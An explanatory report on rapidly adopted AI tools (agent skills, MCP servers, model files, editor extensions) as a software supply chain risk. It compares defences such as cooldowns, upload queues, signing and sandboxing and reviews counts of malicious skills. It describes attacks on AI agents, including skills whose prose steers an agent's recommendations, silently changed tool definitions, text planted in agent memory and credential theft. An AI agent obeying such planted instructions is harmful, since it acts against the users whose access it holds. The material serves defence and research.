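# Rapid adoption of new AI tools as a software supply chain risk

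## What developers install when they adopt an AI tool

A software supply chain attack reaches its victims through software they chose to install. The attacker puts malicious code into a component that a company's developers will download themselves, rather than breaking into the company's computers. The component usually comes from a registry, a public service from which anyone can download components by name. The best-known registries, npm for the JavaScript language and PyPI for Python, both have a long history of these attacks.

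Developers now fetch AI tools in much the same way. They download models, add AI assistants to their code editors, and connect agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by running commands and calling other programs) to new sources of data. Much of this is very recent. Anthropic introduced its format for agent skills in October 2025, and *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) already describes several dozen products that use it and marketplaces with hundreds of thousands of skills. Raw counts like these overstate how many tools are usable. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports that fewer than half of the 17,630 listings crawled from six marketplaces for tool servers were valid projects. Many of the others were placeholders, copies or abandoned prototypes.

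### Five kinds of tool

A package is a bundle of reusable code that other programs build on. Anyone with an account on npm or PyPI may publish one under any name not already taken. Installing a package also installs the packages it depends on, and the ones those depend on, so a single command can fetch code from dozens of strangers. For years, npm also ran any setup scripts in these packages during installation. Since version 12 of the npm program, in July 2026, it skips them unless the developer has explicitly allowed them, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). The package's main code still runs later, when the developer's own program imports it. A Python source package can run code during installation, while a prebuilt one normally runs nothing until import. In every case, the code has the access rights of the person who ran the command,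 so it can read any file that person can read.

A model file holds the weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with an account can upload one to Hugging Face, the main registry for models. Loading a file in the safetensors format doesn't run any code stored in it. The older pickle format, which Python uses to save objects, stores instructions for rebuilding them, and those instructions can call other functions on the machine. Opening a pickle file can therefore run an attacker's code, although recent versions of PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, block most of this by default. Some models also come with their own Python code, which the loading software runs if the user enables an option. Such code runs with the permissions of the program that loads the model.

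Many AI coding assistants are editor extensions, which add features to the program in which a developer writes code. Anyone may register as a publisher of extensions for Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's editor. According to Visual Studio Code's *Extension runtime security*, Microsoft's marketplace scans each new version for malware before release and gives a blue check mark to publishers who have proved that they own a web domain and have kept a good standing for six months. An extension's publisher decides what sets its code running, and the choices in Visual Studio Code's *Activation Events* include opening a Python file, invoking a command and starting the editor. Once running, the extension can do anything the editor can, including changing files, making network requests and launching other programs. The first time a user installs an extension from an outside publisher, the editor asks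 them to confirm that they trust the publisher, and it treats that publisher as trusted afterwards.

A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an AI agent loads to learn a task. The only required file, SKILL.md, contains a name and a description followed by ordinary prose, so writing a skill takes no programming ability. Li and colleagues found no marketplace that ties publishers to a verified identity, and the major community marketplaces require no security review. ClawHub, the registry for the open-source agent OpenClaw, is one of the community registries for skills. A developer who copies someone else's code project may also get a skills folder with it, without going through a registry. Datadog Security Labs' *Malicious skills supply chain risks in coding agents with dynamic context* documents this route for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

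Agent Skills' *Specification* describes how skills load in stages. At startup, the agent reads only the name and description of each installed skill. It reads the full instructions once it judges from the description that the skill fits the task, and it opens further files as the instructions call for them. The agent runs a skill's scripts and receives only their output, so the model never sees the code, according to Anthropic's *Agent Skills*. Anthropic also says that Claude Code lets a skill contain commands that run before the model has seen any of the skill's instructions. A skill can therefore cause harm through its scripts, like any program, and also through its prose, because the agent treats the prose as instructions.

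A skill's permissions depend on where it runs. Through Anthropic's API, it runs in an isolated container with no network access, while in Claude Code it has the same network access as any other program on the user's computer. The skill's author can list the tools it may use in a field that the specification labels experimental. Li and colleagues point out that Claude Code applies this list, but Anthropic's kit for building agents does not read it. Users therefore cannot tell from the list alone whether it limits the skill.

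An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an AI application through the Model Context Protocol, a standard introduced in November 2024. A tool might look up the weather or query a company database. Local servers run as processes on the user's own machine, with the same rights as the application that starts them. Remote servers run on their operator's machines, and the application reaches them at a web address. A remote server's operator receives whatever the agent sends, can use any access the developer has granted, and supplies text that the agent will read, but cannot directly read the developer's disk.

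To publish a server in the official MCP Registry, a person must prove control of a GitHub account or web domain, which then becomes part of the server's registered name. The registry's entries point to a package on npm or PyPI, or to a remote address. The registry itself contains no code, according to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, and its maintainers leave security scanning to those package registries and to the marketplaces that copy the entries.

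### What a developer's machine holds

Most of these tools run with the developer's own access rights, which are unusually valuable. Cloud keys give access to the employer's servers and databases. Model API keys give programs paid access to commercial AI models, and a thief can easily use or resell them until the owner notices the bill. Publishing tokens may be the worst loss, because whoever holds one can release a new version of the developer's packages and use it to attack everyone who installs it.

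Many of these credentials sit in ordinary files at well-known locations. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* gives an example of a single startup command that launches a package and then sends the user's private SSH key, which logs the user in to other machines, to an outside website. Li and colleagues cite a real campaign that ran through July 2026 and used malicious skills to collect SSH keys, cloud credentials and package publishing tokens from developers' machines and automated build servers. The skills were installed more than 1.7 million times before the campaign ended. The number of victims is probably smaller, since one person or build server can install the same skill many times.

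### From a name to running code

An imaginary weather server from the MCP Registry's documentation can illustrate where attacks enter. In the example, the registry lists "weather v1.2.0", and the entry points to an npm package called weather-mcp.

A developer starts with a tool's name, which may come from a search, a colleague, a blog post, or an agent's suggestion. At this step the developer may pick a look-alike, a malicious item whose name or publisher imitates a genuine one, such as a package called weather-mpc. Name checks help to varying degrees. The MCP Registry can show which GitHub account published an entry, but the developer still has to know which account is the right one. Microsoft's marketplace stops authors from taking the names of official publishers and popular extensions, but this does little to protect a new tool that is not yet popular. Skills often have no name check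 at all. *Agent Skill Supply Chain Risks*, by ramimac, observes that skill names carry no publisher prefix, so a malicious skill can use the exact name of a genuine one.

Next the developer copies a line of configuration into the AI application, typically a command that tells npm to fetch weather-mcp and run it. If the line gives no version number, npm fetches the newest version. This makes the developer vulnerable to a takeover, an attack that publishes malicious code under a genuine project's name. For example, an attacker who has stolen the maintainer's publishing token could release malicious code as version 1.2.1, and the developer would get it despite choosing the right name and publisher. The same can happen through any package that weather-mcp depends on.

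Then the program starts. The new block on installation scripts gives little protection here, because the command is meant to run the package immediately. The application requests a list of tool names and descriptions from the server and passes it to the model, which uses it to determine when to call each tool.

The list of tools can change later. In an example from the Model Context Protocol (2026) specification, the application may reuse a list for five minutes before asking again, and the server can send a notice at any time that its tools have changed, so that the application fetches the new list. This feature has legitimate uses, but it also allows a silent change, in which a tool's description, behavior or connections change while its name and identifiers stay the same. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) describes developers of malicious servers who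 alter tool definitions after installation to extract data. The operator of a remote server can also replace the entire program behind the same address without publishing anything.

Skills have a similar weakness. According to Li and colleagues, the user's approval applies to the skill's identity, not to a particular version of its contents. If someone edits the instructions after installation, the edited text is approved too.

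### The basic defences

Package registries and their users use a handful of techniques to defend against look-alike packages and takeovers. Several depend on a hash, a short string of characters that a program computes from a file's contents. Any change to the file gives a different hash, and with a modern hash function nobody can practically construct a different file with the same hash.

Pinning means fixing an installation to one exact version, ideally by its hash. A pinned project won't install the attacker's version 1.2.1 until somebody decides to move to it. Pinning doesn't protect a developer who pinned a malicious version.

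A lock file pins every package a project uses, including indirect dependencies that the developer never named. The package manager (the program that installs packages) records each package's exact version, and usually its hash, in the lock file. A command that fetches and runs a single package, like the one for weather-mcp, works outside any project and so does not use a project's lock file.

Trusted publishing addresses token theft by having the registry issue a short-lived credential to a named build workflow, an automated process that turns source code into a package. Maintainers no longer need to store a long-lived token that a thief could copy. GitHub, which runs npm, is pushing maintainers towards trusted publishing. From around January 2027, tokens that skip two-factor authentication will no longer be able to publish a package directly. Stéphane Robert notes on a personal blog that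 maintainers who do not build on one of the large commercial platforms cannot use trusted publishing and have to keep using tokens.

A provenance attestation is a signed record of the source repository and build process an item came from. It is usually produced during an automated build. A user can check it to see whether a package came from its stated project, but it is not evidence that the source code is harmless.

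Exposure time is the time between a malicious version's publication and its removal or quarantine. Everyone who installs the version during that time receives the attacker's code, and removing the version from the registry usually doesn't remove the copies on their machines. Visual Studio Code is an exception because it automatically uninstalls extensions on Microsoft's block list.

A cooldown blocks any version published less than a set time ago. The wait is meant to outlast the exposure time, so it works only if somebody else finds the problem before it ends. The package manager pnpm has imposed a 24-hour cooldown by default since April 2026, while npm offers one but leaves it off by default, according to Robert. Visual Studio Code waits two hours before it updates extensions automatically, and InfoQ (2026) reports that extensions from Microsoft, GitHub and OpenAI are exempt from this wait.

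These defences were built for packages, which are files with numbered versions that many people and security firms examine soon after release. AI tools fit that description to varying degrees. Users of a remote MCP server have no file to hash, and a skill can cause harm through plain English alone, without any code. New tools also attract users before anyone has examined them, sometimes within days of release. Defences built for packages may not work under these conditions, and their effectiveness may differ between a model file and a skill.

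## Four views of the risk and the remedy

Security specialists disagree about how much the defences built for packages will help users of AI tools. Some of the disagreement has little to do with AI, since developers were already arguing in late 2025 about whether to wait before installing ordinary packages. The positions fall into four groups, though many writers would accept parts of more than one.

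### AI tools are packages, so lock, sign and wait

Google (2023) argued that makers of machine learning models can and should protect them with SLSA and Sigstore, which already existed for ordinary software. SLSA is a framework for grading how well a build process resists tampering, and Sigstore is a service for signing files. In slides for a webinar at the US standards agency NIST, Maruseac (2024) compared training a model to building a program, and the finished model to the finished package. Tampering with either can let an attacker run code on the victim's machine or leak data. Maruseac concluded that there is no need to build new protections from scratch, but also listed differences, such as the way models mix data, code and configuration.

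Signing may matter even more for models than for programs. Google (2025) describes a model as an uninspectable collection of weights. A reviewer can try to read a program's source code, but cannot look through billions of weights for signs of tampering. A signature lets the user check that nobody has changed the file since its maker released it. Google Cloud points out that when a pretrained model turns out to have a vulnerability, developers can also use records of origin to find the other models built on it. The position paper *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) applies the same thinking to the adapters, datasets and packages that automated pipelines combine with a model.

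LiteLLM is a Python package that lets programs call many companies' models through one interface. In 2026, attackers published versions of it that stole credentials. PyPI's *Incident Report*, by its security staff Mike Fiedler and Seth Larson, recommends that developers use lock files with hashes and wait, for example, three days before installing new releases, and that maintainers use trusted publishing, two-factor authentication and safer release workflows. None of this advice is specific to AI. Fiedler and Larson explain that most malware on PyPI arrives as new packages, often look-alikes, while this kind enters packages that many people already use. Each theft of publishing tokens lets the attackers take over more packages, a cycle that these measures should help to break.

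William Woodruff, an engineer who works on Python tools, made the best-known case for cooldowns in November 2025. Attackers may prepare for weeks or months, but once they publish a malicious version, somebody usually finds it within days. A user who waits out those days before upgrading avoids most attacks with almost no downside. In *We should all be using dependency cooldowns*, Willison (2025) summarizes Woodruff's argument by saying that the people most at risk are those who automatically apply upgrades on the day of release.

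One objection to cooldowns is that if everybody waited, nobody would discover the attack. *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up* (Brockmeier, 2026) reports Woodruff's reply that security companies, maintainers and registries all have strong reasons to look for malware before it reaches users. He also expects that some people will always want the newest version. He doesn't present cooldowns as a complete solution, and calls supply chain security "a social trust problem, not a purely technical one".

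Supporters of signing are also careful about what it proves. LWN's *Woodruff* quotes him as saying that trusted publishing is just a form of authentication and cannot show whether a package is safe. The SLSA project explained the limits of its method after attackers published malicious npm packages with genuine attestations. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) states that an attestation records what happened during a build, and that users need their own policy to decide whether that was good enough.

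A change in a project's publisher identity or attestations is often the most useful signal. PyPI's *Security Model* describes a user who has seen a project's releases come from one publisher identity and then receives a release from a different identity, or with no attestation. The user's software can detect the change automatically. snarky.ca's *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations* recommends recording these details in the lock file so that a person reviewing an update can see if they disappear.

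All this advice assumes that an AI tool arrives as a fixed file whose contents determine what it does, and that somebody else will find a malicious version before the waiting period ends. The first assumption fits a model in the safetensors format well but a remote MCP server poorly. Even ordinary software can violate it. Astral, which makes Python tools and uses pinning, attestations and cooldowns together, warns that a pinned component can still download the latest version of something else when it runs. Astral checks for this by hand because automated tools detect it poorly.

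### The registry should check new releases first

Cal Paterson agrees that new releases should wait, but thinks the registry should impose the delay. On npm and PyPI, a new version becomes available to everyone within seconds of publication. *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* calls this a historical accident and proposes an upload queue. The registry would hold each new version for a few days before offering it to the public. During that time, security companies could scan it, anyone could read a list of the changes, and volunteers could test it.

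Paterson's practical argument is that a queue requires fewer people to act than cooldowns do. Cooldowns require every package manager to add the feature and every project to set it up. Even a careful developer loses the protection by running a single install command outside a configured project. A queue requires one change by the registry and protects even people who have never heard of supply chain attacks. A reader commenting on Brockmeier's article similarly argued that the work takes the fewest hours if the registry does it, because users outnumber developers and developers outnumber registry operators.

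He also objects to cooldowns on moral grounds. In his view, a cooldown works because people who haven't set one up install the malicious version and get hacked, which alerts everyone else. "I don't want my security to depend on someone else getting hacked first", he writes.

A queue would also make takeovers harder. In most supply chain attacks, the real maintainers did not authorize the release and may not know about it. If the registry notified them when a new version entered the queue, they could stop it before anyone installed it, which would make stolen publishing tokens much less useful to attackers.

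The Debian operating system already makes new packages wait, normally for two to ten days, before they enter its "testing" version. Nesbitt (2026), in *Package managers need to cool down*, notes that systems such as Fedora and Homebrew also put a human reviewer between a program's developer and its users. He sees cooldowns as an attempt to add a similar review period to registries that never had one.

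Paterson thinks the argument is even stronger for AI, because text files can now do what only programs could do before. He is building a registry called Soapstones, where AI agents store and share instructions for tasks such as looking up exchange rates. He thinks it would be "madness" to rely on asking the agents to be careful with recent uploads. Instead, moderators check each upload for attacks, and the agent's owner checks that the agent hasn't included anything private, such as an API key.

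Registries for AI tools have started to check what they distribute. After researchers reported malicious skills in February 2026, ClawHub began scanning skills with its own tool, ClawScan, and with VirusTotal, which runs files through many malware detectors. ClawHub later added a tool from NVIDIA, according to Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks.

Debian's maintainers choose what to include, while PyPI receives 700 to 800 new projects a day, not counting new versions of existing ones. Human review of every release looks unrealistic at that rate, but holding and scanning releases automatically looks feasible. Paterson suggests that registries could charge companies for faster human review. He adds that Microsoft owns npm and that the foundation behind PyPI recently received $1.5 million from Anthropic, partly for supply chain security.

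An upload queue helps only if inspectors can find malicious releases before anyone installs them. The attack on LiteLLM leaves it unclear whether they can. PyPI acted after reports from "concerned users", and some of them may have noticed the malware only because they had installed it. In the same campaign, however, reports from a pool of trusted reporters triggered an automatic quarantine of another package, telnyx. A queue also covers only what passes through a registry that can delay its release. That excludes a skills folder inside a copied code project and later changes to the program behind a remote MCP server.

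### Agent tools differ in kind

Unit 42 argues that agent skills have a different threat model from npm and PyPI packages. Conventional malware often needs a technical flaw to get past the limits around it, but a malicious skill can instruct an agent that already has access to files, a command line and the user's logged-in accounts. The agent can follow those instructions with all of its own authority, so installing the skill can amount to handing over the agent's identity.

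Unit 42's best example is a skill called money-radar, which offered advice on banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges. Its instructions required the agent to start every session by downloading a list of products from the publisher's website and to always use the list's links, which earned the publisher a commission. By editing the list, the publisher could alter what the agent recommended without changing the skill.

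The usual defences do little here. Pinning would keep the skill's text from changing, but not the list of products it downloads. An attestation would confirm only where the skill came from. The skill passed the detection tools in use at the time, perhaps because a legitimate skill might also download a list of products. Unit 42 recommends watching which outside addresses a skill contacts and comparing them with its documentation.

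Other security companies make related arguments about OpenClaw, the agent that uses ClawHub's skills. Zenity's *OpenClaw Security* criticizes OpenClaw for running without a sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can reach. It also warns that users keep connecting more accounts without reconsidering what an attacker could do with them. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* points to the agent's memory, which stores web pages, user commands and skill output without recording which to trust. Text that a skill plants there could influence the agent much later, perhaps after the user has removed the skill.

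Some security companies want checks to continue after installation. eSecurityPlanet's *Over 41% of Popular OpenClaw Skills Found to Contain Security Vulnerabilities* quotes the founder of the security firm ClawSecure, who says that one scan at installation is not enough because the code can change at any time. SentinelOne's *ClawSec* presents a free set of tools that keeps checking what an agent runs and where its data goes. ClawSec is also a collection of skills, so the user has to trust its publisher too.

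Academic research supports part of this argument, since Gaire and colleagues and Li and colleagues both describe tools that can change after installation. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, takes a more moderate position. Its *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) describes challenges that traditional security measures cannot meet alone, which suggests adding to those measures instead of replacing them.

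Unit 42 probably overstates the contrast between skills and packages. It says that language runtimes and containers often limit conventional malware, but packages usually run without such limits on a developer's own machine. Most of the malicious skills it describes in detail also led users to download ordinary Mac malware, which a sandbox or malware scanner could in principle stop. Skills like money-radar are better evidence that skills pose a different kind of risk, because the harm comes from advice the agent gives while working as instructed.

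The case for watching or restricting agents depends on how often a tool's harmful behaviour appears only when it runs, and on whether a company can restrict an agent enough to prevent harm without making it useless. For example, blocking an agent's internet access stops it from sending out stolen keys, but also prevents ordinary tasks such as looking up the weather.

### Delay has its own price

The blog insanitybit replied to Woodruff's argument for cooldowns the day after he published it. According to the reply, a cooldown delays every release, including those that fix bugs and security holes. Past attacks also may not show that cooldowns work, because the attackers could assume that many targets would update quickly. If most people waited, attackers might design malware to stay hidden for longer, and nobody has data on attacks under those conditions.

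Making an exception for security fixes gives attackers a new opening. An attacker who has taken over a package could publish a malicious version and then report a vulnerability in the previous one. Users would see an urgent fix and install it immediately.

The reply attributes most of the attacks to two older problems, stolen credentials and programs with far more access than they need. It argues against giving packages unrestricted access to files and websites while they are being installed. It favors the model used for browser extensions, which declare the permissions they need and require the user to approve any later changes to those permissions. Under this system, installing a malicious package quickly would still be a mistake, but the package could do much less damage.

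Savio argues in *Dependency cooldowns considered harmful* that known vulnerabilities are a more common danger than malicious releases, so a cooldown on every package protects against the wrong problem and gets in the way of tools that install fixes. A reader of Brockmeier's article noted that language models make it easier to study a published fix, work out which vulnerability it closes and write an attack. Another reader replied that most reported vulnerabilities don't matter for their own systems, because other protections already block them. Both could be right, since a late fix is much riskier for a public website than for an internal tool.

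Sonatype, a supply chain security company, takes a similar position for businesses. Its *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* begins with the claim that "Open source does not move too fast." Sonatype argues that the problem is that companies don't know which releases to trust, and that a release's age is weak evidence. Some malware waits before acting or is aimed at a particular target, and can go unnoticed for longer than any reasonable delay. Developers may also find ways around security rules that slow their work. Sonatype would instead inspect each release, quarantine the suspicious ones and let the rest through. It accepts short delays as a backup.

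Supporters of cooldowns have partly answered the complaint about late fixes. PyPI tells developers to combine a cooldown with a scan for known vulnerabilities, and notes that two popular update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, let security fixes through by default. According to Nesbitt, the package manager for the Elixir language lifts its cooldown when the installed version has a known vulnerability. These exceptions help with genuine fixes, but attackers could still exploit them with a fake vulnerability report. One of Brockmeier's readers doubted that attackers would want to do this, since a vulnerability report draws attention to the release.

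The complaint also applies less to new tools than to updates, because a developer who waits a week before trying a new MCP server is not running an old, vulnerable copy in the meantime. The developer loses a week of using the tool, which may be a real loss in a fast-moving field but is not a security risk. Yet some existing rules delay only updates, where waiting carries more risk. Visual Studio Code, for example, delays automatic extension updates but not first-time installs.

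Critics of delay are right only if late fixes do more harm than the malicious releases a short wait would have avoided, and if the speed of adoption matters less than stolen credentials and excessive permissions. OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, warns that AI coding tools are adding outside components faster than teams can review them, which is a reason to doubt the claim about speed.

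### Who sells what

Much of the case for watching agents as they run comes from companies that sell ways to do it. Unit 42's article on ClawHub lists several Palo Alto Networks products, including one that monitors AI tools on employees' computers. Zenity, SentinelOne and ClawSecure also sell security products or services. Sonatype sells the inspection system it recommends instead of waiting. But Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, recommends a one-week cooldown in *Feeling the heat from Malicious Packages?* (2026).

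The other writers have interests too, though mostly less commercial ones. Alpha-Omega, a project that funds open-source security, supports Fiedler's and Larson's jobs at PyPI. William Woodruff's EuroPython conference biography lists him as an employee of OpenAI, which now owns Astral, and as a maintainer of Sigstore. Paterson is developing a registry with an upload queue.

A commercial interest doesn't make a company's evidence false. Unit 42 published hashes of the malicious skills it found, so other researchers can check its descriptions. Vendors' claims about how well their own products work deserve more suspicion.

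Even a free defence such as a cooldown, which means waiting before installing a new release, relies on security companies. Paterson accused people who wait of free-riding on other users. Woodruff replied that they were free-riding on security companies, which have a financial incentive to find malware quickly. If he is right, a cooldown protects users only when they install the kinds of tool that those companies scan.

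### Where the views fit together

A cooldown and an upload queue impose the same kind of delay. They differ mainly in that users have to opt in to a cooldown, while a queue applies by default and users who want releases sooner have to opt out. Woodruff has said he would prefer upload queues, but that registries would struggle to end instant distribution now that developers expect it. The community-run Ruby registry gem.coop offers a compromise. Developers who add "/cooldown" to its web address receive new releases only after 48 hours, without changing their package manager.

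The other proposals also overlap. The insanitybit reply recommends sandboxing, but also that publishers sign releases and record them in a public log. Unit 42 advises users to verify a skill's publisher and read the skill's files line by line, but also to monitor network traffic. A company could follow nearly all of this advice at once by reviewing and pinning a tool, checking where it came from, delaying routine updates but not security fixes, and running the tool in a sandbox.

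Few companies have time to take every measure, and some measures may not work at all for some tools. The remaining disagreement is largely about which measures prevent the most harm, and the four groups differ on five factual questions.

1. **Do attackers follow popularity, and does fast uptake increase the harm?** Zenity says that attackers exploit users' trust in trending agent tools. The insanitybit reply and Sonatype put the blame elsewhere, on weak permissions and on poor knowledge of which releases to trust. If attackers mainly choose targets with weak security, slower adoption will help less than better credentials and narrower permissions.

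2. **Does waiting protect users of AI tools?** Woodruff's argument needs somebody to find malicious releases within days. This seems to happen often for popular packages, but fewer people may be inspecting skills or MCP servers. The benefit also has to outweigh the cost of late fixes.

3. **Can users fix an AI tool to a version that somebody has reviewed?** PyPI's advice to use lock files assumes that they can. A skill that downloads new instructions, or a remote server that its operator can replace at any time, might make the review worthless soon after it ends.

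4. **What does proof of origin establish?** An attestation can expose an impostor who has no access to the genuine project's build process. It offers much less protection when the attacker has taken over that process, or when the genuine publisher is the attacker. The value of signing therefore depends on how often each of these happens.

5. **Can scanning tell malicious tools from useful ones, or does restricting them protect more?** Paterson and Sonatype both rely on inspection before use. Unit 42's examples suggest that some harmful skills look much like useful ones until they run. Restriction avoids the need to tell them apart, but only if the tool can still do its job with fewer permissions.

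## What the records of malicious packages, extensions and skills show

All five questions depend on records of past attacks. Several groups keep such records, but they count differently. Some count each package name once, while others count every published version or every copy of the same skill. The groups also define "malicious" differently, so a figure such as "157 malicious skills" means little unless the reader knows what the group counted and which definition it used.

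### Packages

The main open collection for packages is OpenSSF's malicious-packages repository. Security companies and individual researchers send in reports, and OpenSSF publishes them in OSV, a standard format for vulnerability records that many scanning tools can read. An entry normally covers one package name and lists the affected versions, so a look-alike that nobody installed is one entry, just like a takeover of a package with millions of users. The "malicious" label usually comes from whoever sent the report, and OpenSSF withdraws reports that turn out to be wrong.

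A single campaign can dominate a collection like this. In November 2025, Amazon's security researchers reported more than 150,000 npm packages from a scheme to collect cryptocurrency rewards meant for open-source developers. The packages were mostly junk and didn't steal from the people who installed them, but OpenSSF recorded them as malicious. On a chart of entries over time, this one spam campaign would look like a huge rise in attacks.

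The older *Backstabber's Knife Collection*, which Ohm, Plate and colleagues published in 2020, is far smaller but describes each attack in more detail. It contains 174 malicious packages from npm, PyPI and RubyGems, the registry for the Ruby language, dating from November 2015 to November 2019. About 61% were look-alikes, and 56% ran their malicious code during installation. On average, the packages were available for 209 days before anyone publicly reported them. That average is out of date, because far more companies now scan new packages soon after release. Registries delete malware once they find it, so the collection leaves out packages whose files nobody had kept.

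### Extensions

Researchers who study malicious editor extensions face the same problem of disappearing files. *VSMEx*, a dataset prepared for a security conference in June 2026, follows Microsoft's published lists of malicious and removed extensions for Visual Studio Code and saves each extension's files and description before they disappear from the marketplace. Access is restricted because the files are working malware. The dataset relies on Microsoft's lists, so it can't include extensions that Microsoft never noticed.

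Counts of extensions differ greatly depending on whether they cover malicious code or suspicious behaviour. Microsoft (2025) reported in June 2025 that it had reviewed 136 extensions for malicious code so far that year and removed 110. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) cites an earlier study that found suspicious behaviour in 5.6% of 52,000 extensions, or about 2,900. Suspicious behaviour is a much looser test than malice, because a harmless extension may also read configuration files or contact a server. Some of the 2,900 may well have been malicious, but neither Microsoft's count nor the study's shows how many.

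Open VSX is a separate registry, run by the Eclipse Foundation, that serves many editors built from Visual Studio Code's open-source code. It seems to have no equivalent of VSMEx, so most figures come from security companies' reports on single campaigns. In the summer of 2026, Manifold Security found 77 extensions that imitated genuine developer tools but came from unrelated accounts. SC Media's *77 malicious extensions found on open vsx marketplace* (2026) reports that 58 of them sent out basic details such as the computer's name, while the other 19 gathered more. None read source code or credentials, and their purpose is still unclear. TechRepublic's *77 Counterfeit Open VSX Extensions Collected Developer and CI/CD Data* (2026) also mentions 150 look-alikes, a higher count presumably because it includes some that sent nothing. The size of the campaign therefore depends on whether one counts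 all the look-alikes (150), those that collected data (77) or those that collected more than basic details (19).

Other reports use a different unit. Pluto Security (2026) counts each version of an extension separately, so five updates to one extension would add five to its total. It links 58 versions to one campaign, 43 of them through direct evidence.

Attackers also take over genuine extensions. In January 2026, they published malware through four established Open VSX extensions from the same developer, apparently using a stolen publishing token, according to The Hacker News (2026).

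### Skills

In the best-known study of malicious skills, *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 98,380 skills in January 2026 from two community sites that index skills stored on GitHub. They searched the scripts and instructions for 14 suspicious patterns, such as code that reads API keys, and used a language model to look for manipulative instructions. This left 4,287 candidates.

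They then ran each candidate in an isolated container with fake credentials, and watched which files it opened and where it sent data. Of the candidates, 762 set off at least one alarm. Two researchers independently reviewed all 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the original collection. To count as malicious, a skill had to show both harmful behaviour, such as stealing credentials or running downloaded code, and signs that its author intended the abuse. Most of the rejected skills were legitimate security tools, such as password managers and programs for testing a company's defences.

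One publisher was responsible for 85 of the 157 skills. Each imitated a different brand, but all contained the same 26 lines, including an assurance that the user's credentials would never leave the machine.

The method also missed attacks. The researchers didn't run the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern, so they would have missed any attacks among them. They rechecked 413 unconfirmed candidates, a tenth of them all, and found that 1.9% were real attacks that needed several sessions to unfold. At that rate, the full set of unconfirmed candidates would include about 80 such attacks. Another 93.2% of the sample contained code that waits for a trigger, which did not occur during a test of at most 60 seconds. If even a small share of that code was harmful, the true total would be several times higher. Liu and colleagues therefore call 157 a lower bound, but that holds only if all 157 labels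 are correct.

*MalSkillBench* has a much larger total of 3,944 malicious skills, but attackers wrote only 703 of them. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) generated another 3,214 by having a language model plant known attack patterns in harmless skills, and the remaining 27 came from the test files of existing scanners. Each generated skill had to pass an automated check after an agent ran it, although a skill that attacked through its instructions could pass even if the agent recognised the attack and refused. The generated skills cover 108 combinations of attack method, behaviour and hiding place in roughly equal numbers, so they are useful for testing scanners but don't show how often attackers use each combination.

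Guo and colleagues found the 703 real malicious skills by starting from those named in public security reports. They then looked for other skills by the same accounts and recovered deleted files from the code repositories' history. This is a sensible way to recover lost evidence, but it favors skills linked to cases already reported. The skills came from 50 accounts on ClawHub, two of which had published 569 of them.

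In *MALSKILLS*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a detection tool of the same name to scan 150,108 distinct skills from seven registries, including ClawHub and both of the sites that Liu and colleagues had searched. The tool flagged 620, and human reviewers confirmed 400. They confirmed 230 of the 252 skills flagged on ClawHub, but only 25 of the 97 flagged on Skills Directory. Reporting the raw output for Skills Directory would have overstated the problem nearly fourfold. The platforms had not yet confirmed any of the 400 when the paper appeared.

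Wang and colleagues also tried to reuse the earlier set of 157 skills, but could retrieve only 57. The published version of the original detection pipeline flagged just six of these. The original labels weren't necessarily wrong, since the repositories may have changed in the meantime, but the result shows how quickly this kind of evidence becomes hard to check.

### The November 2026 re-examination

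For *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) re-examined the real-world skills in both datasets to get reliable labels for testing scanners. They obtained the 157 skills directly from the original researchers, which avoided the problem of missing files.

They judged each skill by its author's apparent intent and by whether its behaviour could cause damage. They called a skill malicious if it was designed to compromise its user, and suspicious if the intent was unclear, for instance because it contained unexplained hidden instructions. They called a skill with a legitimate purpose risky if it could still do damage, and benign otherwise. They also removed duplicates, meaning skills with identical file names and contents.

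| | Liu and colleagues | MalSkillBench, real-world skills |
|---|---|---|
| Original entries, all labelled malicious | 157 | 703 |
| Left after removing duplicates | 157 | 193 |
| Malicious | 95 | 148 |
| Suspicious or risky | 28 | 26 |
| Benign | 34 | 19 |

The new labels lower the share of malicious skills in the first dataset from 0.16% of the 98,380 collected to about 0.10%. More than a fifth of the skills originally labeled malicious were harmless. Some of those now labeled suspicious may be real attacks, so a fair estimate is between 95 and 123 malicious skills.

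Most of the fall in the second dataset came instead from removing exact copies, which made up 510 of the 703 entries. Each copy was a separate listing that a developer could have found and installed, so the larger number is a reasonable measure of how much malicious material was on display, apart from some wrong labels. But it overstates how many different attacks people have designed. The 703 entries are also a poor test of how well a scanner copes with variety, because a scanner that recognised only one much-copied skill could score very well. Wang and colleagues also found many copies when they recovered 597 reported skills from ClawHub's history, of which only 100 were different.

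Even the corrected figures overstate the variety. The publisher with 85 imitations put a different brand name in each, so none was an exact copy and removing duplicates left them all in the count. Everyone else published only 72 of the 157 skills, so at least 23 of the 95 malicious skills must be this publisher's, and the number could be much higher.

Liu and colleagues had reported all 157 skills, and the registries removed or delisted every one. Liu and colleagues took this as independent confirmation of their labels, but the re-examination also undermines that confirmation. Since 34 of those skills now look benign, the removals mainly show that registry maintainers act on researchers' reports. According to Yang and colleagues, neither of the two sites runs its own scanner.

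The new labels are judgements too. Two security researchers had read all 703 entries in MalSkillBench and considered each one malicious, yet a second team disagreed about 45 of the 193 distinct skills. Intent is hard to infer from files alone, because a command that downloads and runs a program may be an attack or a normal installation step, depending on what the program does and who controls the website. Yang and colleagues did not re-examine the 400 skills from MalSkills, so the figure of 400 is provisional.

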